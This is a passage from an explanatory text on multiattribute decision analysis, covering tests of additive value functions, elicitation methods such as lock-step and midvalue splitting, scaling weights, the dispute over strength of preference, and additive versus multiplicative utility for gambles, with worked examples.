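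We can learn about method from these experiments, but they are weak evidence about preferences. Masking and suppression between the ears have no obvious counterpart in a choice between money and time, and additive loudness gives us no reason to expect additive preferences. The listeners also made hundreds of judgements about sounds they could hear, whereas a client in an interview answers a few questions about imagined options.

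### Tests on preferences

*A Model of Riskless Choice* (Adams and Fagot, 1956) describes an early experiment on preferences, in which people imagined themselves as employers choosing among applicants for executive jobs. The applicants differed in intelligence and in ability to handle people, with four levels of each, which gave 16 applicants and 120 possible pairwise comparisons. In 84 of these, one applicant is at least as good on both attributes and better on at least one, so the choice is predictable without additivity. The other 36 involve a tradeoff. Adams and Fagot left the results for a later paper.

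In the closest recent test, Ericson and Noor examined the common assumption that people value a delayed reward by multiplying a score for the amount by a discount for the delay. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, as it does with Maria's xy. They asked 100 people in the United States to choose between a smaller, earlier Amazon gift certificate and a later one for $100. The smaller certificates ranged from $50 to $90 and were dated from the same day to 24 weeks ahead. One participant in ten received the outcome of one of their choices.

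For each smaller amount, Ericson and Noor estimated the date at which receiving $100 would be as good as receiving the smaller amount at date t. In the simplest version, this date is a linear function of t, pt + q, with a separate p and q for each amount. The multiplicative model requires p = 1 + kq, with the same k for every amount.

This requirement is closely related to conjoint commutativity. If the lines for two amounts are pt + q and p′t + q′, applying the first and then the second gives p′(pt + q) + q′, and the opposite order gives p(p′t + q′) + q. These are equal only if (p − 1)/q = (p′ − 1)/q′, which means that both lines have the same k. So the experiment tests a form of commutativity, but by fitting curves to many answers instead of asking the chained questions directly.

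Ericson and Noor rejected the multiplicative model for 68 per cent of the people they analysed, and for 70 per cent when they allowed for a distorted sense of time in that model too. This is substantial evidence against additivity, but only for a selected group. They had excluded 26 people whose choices switched back and forth and another 34 who were so patient that they always chose the $100 on at least one list, which left 40 relatively impatient people. The rejections also depend on the family of curves and on assumptions about the errors.

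Before testing the multiplicative model, Ericson and Noor fitted its simplest version and found that most participants seemed to discount at a constant rate. This finding gave no sign that the model itself was wrong. An analyst who fits an additive function without testing the condition can be misled in the same way.

### What to do after a failure

The first step is to recheck the answers. The analyst can repeat the questions in a different order, then show the person the mismatch and ask whether they want to change anything. The analyst should not press for agreement, because the person may have a good reason for the difference. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) gives the example of a house buyer who values extra space for parties if the house is cheap. If the house is expensive, the buyer has no money left for parties, and the extra space only means more cleaning.

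The reason may help the analyst find better attributes. Suppose Tom says that he does paid work in the time he saves, and that each minute saved per day earns him $1 a week. His total money at the end of the week is then z = x + y. If the analyst replaces money left from the allowance with total money, Tom's value function y(x + y) becomes yz. Its logarithm is ln y + ln z, so his preferences are additive in the new attributes. The analyst then has to describe every route by total money and time saved, and should repeat the test to check Tom's explanation.

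If no better attributes are available, the analyst can restrict the range, because an additive function may be accurate enough when the serious options are close together. In the earlier test, the discrepancy was less than ten cents for routes that leave Tom $16 to $18 and save him 5 to 7 minutes. The scores apply only to that range, and a route outside it would require another test.

The last resort is a non-additive function, and adding a product term isn't always enough. The function

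v = f(x) + g(y) + k f(x)g(y)

seems to include an interaction, but 1 + kv = [1 + kf(x)][1 + kg(y)]. As Luce and Steingrimsson note for loudness, a logarithm turns this product into a sum when k is positive and the scores are not negative. Preferences that fail the test need a function that no such transformation can make additive, such as Tom's.

Morton's example of a non-additive model is the quality-adjusted life year, which multiplies the length of a life by a score for its quality. Taking logarithms makes the model additive, except at zero. If a treatment adds no time to a person's life, the quality of that time makes no difference, so even independence fails. An analyst whose options include such cases has to keep the multiplicative form.

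## How is the additive function built, and what do its numbers mean?

If Maria's answers pass the test, an additive value function fits her preferences, but the analyst still has to find the scores f and g. Keeney and Raiffa describe two ways to do this. The lock-step procedure builds matching standard sequences on both attributes. Midvalue splitting repeatedly divides the range of one attribute into parts of equal worth.

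### The lock-step procedure

In this procedure, the analyst builds the grid from the proof by asking Maria for the next level of each attribute in turn, until the levels cover her real options. The analyst assigns scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to her levels of 5, 10, 20 and 40 on each attribute, then plots the scores for each attribute and draws a curve through the points.

The curves give scores for the levels in between. A straight line from $10 to $20 gives $15 a score of 1.5, but the exact score is about 1.58. A smaller first step would reduce this error, but Maria would have to answer more questions. The two attributes share a unit, so the analyst can simply add their scores.

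Bouyssou and Pirlot think analysts seldom use standard sequences because the method is demanding. It needs exact matches, which rules out attributes with only a few levels, and it relies on indifferences, which people tend to hold less firmly than preferences. Many of the options are imaginary, so they are harder to judge than real ones. Each answer also builds on earlier ones, so an early mistake affects later results.

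Suppose Maria says that the first time step ends at 12 minutes instead of 10, a 20 per cent error, and makes no other mistake. The money level with a score of 2 then comes out as $24 instead of $20, and the level with a score of 3 as $57.60 instead of $40, a 44 per cent error.

### Midvalue splitting

A midvalue is the level of an attribute that splits an interval into two parts worth the same amount of another attribute. For money between $10 and $40, the level m is the midvalue if, for some starting time y and some sacrifice δ,

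(10, y) ~ (m, y − δ)
(m, y) ~ (40, y − δ).

Starting from y minutes saved, Maria would give up the same δ minutes for the rise from $10 to m as for the rise from m to $40. If her value function is additive, the two indifferences say

f(10) + g(y) = f(m) + g(y − δ)
f(m) + g(y) = f(40) + g(y − δ).

Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the time scores and leaves f(10) − f(m) = f(m) − f(40), so f(m) is halfway between f(10) and f(40). If the analyst sets f(10) = 0 and f(40) = 1, the midvalue m has a score of one half.

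The analyst can find m by trial. Starting from 20 minutes, Maria would give up 12 minutes to go from $10 to $25, but only 7.5 minutes to go from $25 to $40. The lower part is worth more, so $25 is too high. At $20, she would give up 10 minutes for either part, so $20 is the midvalue. Splitting each half the same way puts the score of 0.25 at about $14.14 and the score of 0.75 at about $28.28. With the midvalue and the two ends, the curve now has five points.

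Maria's starting time affects how many minutes she would give up, but not the midvalue. Starting from 40 minutes, she would give up 20 minutes for each part, and the midvalue would still be $20. *Special Conditions on Tradeoffs* (Harvey, 1987) restates Debreu's theorem that, if preferences are continuous and more of each attribute is better, they have an additive value function exactly when midvalues do not depend on the levels of the other attributes. Tom's preferences fail this condition too. His midvalue between $10 and $40 is about $21.40 when he starts from 5 minutes and about $23.11 when he starts from 20, so no single level can be given a score of one half.

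### Scaling weights

Midvalue splitting produces a scale from 0 to 1 for each attribute, but the two scales have different units. To combine them, the analyst needs scaling weights:

v(x, y) = w₁f(x) + w₂g(y), with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

One more indifference is enough to find the weights. Suppose the routes leave Maria between $10 and $40 and save her between 5 and 40 minutes. She is indifferent between (40, 5) and (10, 20). On her time scale, 20 minutes has a score of two thirds, so w₁ = ⅔w₂. Since the weights sum to 1, the weight is 0.4 for money and 0.6 for time.

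The weights depend on the ranges, so they can change even when Maria's preferences do not. Time's larger weight therefore doesn't mean that time is more important to her than money. If the routes that save more than 20 minutes close, 20 minutes becomes the top of the time scale and gets a score of 1. The same indifference then gives each attribute a weight of 0.5. If no route saves more than 10 minutes, money gets two thirds of the weight and time one third.

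Bouyssou and Pirlot therefore prefer the name "scaling constants". They say that setting these constants by asking which attribute is more important is a common but critical mistake. Morton makes the same point with the question of whether saving money matters more than saving lives, which can't be answered without specifying how much money and how many lives.

Morton recommends asking about swings, which are improvements from the bottom of a scale to the top. In Morton's example, a house buyer compares a price cut from £220,000 to £120,000 with an increase in size from 500 to 700 square feet. The buyer prefers the price cut, so the analyst reduces it until the buyer finds the two equally good, which happens when the price falls only to £180,000. That cut scores 50 out of 100 on the buyer's price scale, so size gets half the weight of price.

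### Fitting scores to stated preferences

Analysts can avoid long chains of exact matches by treating the scores as unknowns. They turn each stated preference into an inequality and each indifference into an equation, then use linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, to search quickly for scores that satisfy them all. This approach also works for attributes with only a few levels.

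Suppose an analyst scores the amounts $10, $25 and $40 and the times 5, 10 and 20 minutes. The analyst sets f(10) and g(5) to 0 and the total for the best combination, (40, 20), to 1. Maria is indifferent between (40, 5) and (10, 20), so f(40) and g(20) are both 0.5. She prefers (25, 5) to (10, 10), so f(25) is greater than g(10).

Many sets of scores still fit Maria's known preferences. One set has f(25) = 0.2 and g(10) = 0.1, and ranks (40, 5) above (25, 10). Another has f(25) = 0.4 and g(10) = 0.3, and reverses that ranking. The analyst can rule out the first set by asking Maria, who prefers (25, 10).

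UTA, one of the oldest methods of this kind, starts with a person's ranking of some options they know well. For a continuous attribute, it approximates the value curve with straight segments. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that when many functions fit the ranking, the one the program returns depends on an arbitrary choice of what to optimise, so the analyst should examine the whole set. If no function fits, the segments may be too coarse, the person may have answered carelessly, or the preferences may not be additive.

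In a related method, MACBETH, people compare two levels of a single attribute and say whether the difference in attractiveness is weak, strong, extreme or somewhere in between. They can do this without weighing money against time. But Maria would then have to judge how strongly she prefers one level to another, rather than which option she would choose.

### The tempting shortcut

The same shift can happen by accident in midvalue splitting. An analyst might ask, "What level gives you half the improvement from $10 to $40?" Smith and Dyer argue that people naturally answer this question without thinking about the other attribute, and that their answers may produce the wrong scores.

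Their example is the person who values a life by a product of three attributes. With three attributes, the corresponding tradeoffs condition isn't needed. The value function is

v = q · l^0.5 · u(c),

where q is health quality, l is length in years, and u(c) is a positive function of yearly consumption. Quality ranges from 0.2 to 1. For someone whose sense of improvement follows this formula, the rise from 0.2 to 0.6 feels as large as the rise from 0.6 to 1, so the intuitive midvalue is 0.6.

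The correct midvalue is about 0.447. Starting from 50 years, the person would give up 40 years to raise quality either from 0.2 to 0.447 or from 0.447 to 1. The additive form of these preferences uses the logarithm of q, but the intuitive answers lead the analyst to use q itself.

This mistake can reverse a ranking. With consumption fixed, suppose the analyst adds a multiple of q to √l. The person is indifferent between 4 years at quality 1 and 16 years at quality 0.5, so the analyst uses 4q + √l. This function gives 4 years at quality 0.5 a value of 4 and 9 years at quality 0.3 a value of 4.2, so it ranks the longer life higher. But the person prefers the shorter life, because their own values for the two lives are 1 and 0.9, leaving out the common factor for consumption.

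Smith and Dyer know of only one application of midvalue splitting with explicit tradeoffs, a study by Roche that Keeney and Raiffa describe. Smith and Dyer doubt that even Roche's subjects considered the other attribute. Finding a midvalue properly requires thinking about two indifference curves at once, which they expect to be very difficult for most people.

### Does strength of preference mean anything?

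Whether the shortcut is legitimate depends partly on whether people can compare improvements. Smith and Dyer give the example of a doctor who rates five cities as places to live, with San Francisco at 100, Boston at 60, Los Angeles at 40, Chicago at 15 and Ann Arbor at 0. These ratings imply that moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago.

Sceptics object that no choice corresponds to this comparison. The doctor can choose between Boston and San Francisco, but nobody can observe her choosing between two improvements with different starting points. The economist Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that, if asked to compare strengths of preference, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant". Sceptics also see no need for strength of preference if the aim is only to help people choose.

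Defenders reply that people understand such comparisons easily. Morton gives the example of a thirsty person on a hot day who slightly prefers iced tea to iced coffee but strongly prefers either to no drink. Morton accepts that nobody can observe strength of preference but finds the idea natural. Dyer reports that people are quite willing to compare improvements, even when money isn't involved.

Smith suggested replacing strength of preference with willingness to pay. If the doctor finds a salary of $100,000 in Los Angeles as good as $120,000 in Ann Arbor, being in Los Angeles is worth $20,000 to her. If such amounts are the same at every salary, the analyst can add them to the salary and rank the jobs by the total. Dyer replied that this already assumes a form of strength of preference, measured in dollars. The method is also restrictive, since every extra dollar must count equally. Maria's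 preferences violate this because she pays more for the same minutes when she has more money left.

An analyst who only has to rank sure options can avoid the dispute by asking tradeoff questions. Someone who takes the shortcut must also assume difference independence, which means that an improvement in one attribute counts as equally large whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer recommend checking this assumption along with preferential independence. It fails in their example because the same improvement in health counts as larger when life is longer.

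The corresponding tradeoffs condition doesn't imply difference independence. Suppose that differences in xy measure how much better Maria finds one route than another. Going from $10 to $20 is then a bigger improvement when a route saves more time, but it always adds about 0.69 to the additive score ln x + ln y. This score ranks every route correctly but misrepresents the sizes of improvements.

Additive scores are unique up to their zero points and a common unit because they are required to add up. Equal differences in Maria's money scores mean that the same gain in time would compensate for either loss of money. But as Harvey notes, an additive value function does not represent degrees of preference.

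### Gambles

Additive scores may also fail when outcomes are uncertain. Analysts rank gambles with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the better gamble has the higher expected number. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, point out that an additive function can rank sure options correctly without ranking gambles correctly by their expected scores.

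Suppose one route leaves Maria with either (10, 10) or (40, 40), with equal chances, because of unpredictable tolls and traffic. Another route gives her (25, 20) for certain. xy and ln x + ln y rank all sure options the same way, but the first route has the higher expected value of xy, while the second has the higher expected value of ln x + ln y.

| Function | Expected value of the uncertain route | Value of the sure route | Higher |
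|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 850 | 500 | Uncertain route |
| ln x + ln y | 5.99 | 6.21 | Sure route |

Maria's answers to the four questions are the same under both functions, so the analyst cannot tell from them which route she would take and has to ask her about gambles.

If Maria's utility function is additive, her preferences between gambles depend only on the separate chances for each attribute. For example, suppose one gamble gives her an equal chance of (10, 10) or (40, 40), and another gives her an equal chance of (10, 40) or (40, 10). Both give her an even chance of $10 or $40 and an even chance of 10 or 40 minutes, so she must be indifferent between them. If her utility is instead xy, she prefers the first gamble, with an expected utility of 850 compared with 400, because it offers a chance of high levels of both attributes together.

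Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes a weaker requirement, utility independence, which means that preferences among gambles on one attribute do not depend on the fixed level of the other. If each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. Keeney found that utility independence held for a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital and had to balance shortages against blood that went out of date.

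The two forms can be told apart by scaling utility from 0 for the worst combination to 1 for the best, then adding the utilities of two mixed combinations. One pairs the best money level with the worst time level, and the other pairs the worst money level with the best time level. In the additive form, their utilities must sum to 1. When both attributes range from 10 to 40, ln x + ln y gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while xy gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

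*A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) gives a quicker check for when a person's utility function is already known to be either multiplicative or additive. Two tradeoff judgements are enough to tell which it is, regardless of the number of attributes. Tradeoffs cannot distinguish the two forms without some information about gambles, because Maria's tradeoffs are the same under xy and ln x + ln y.
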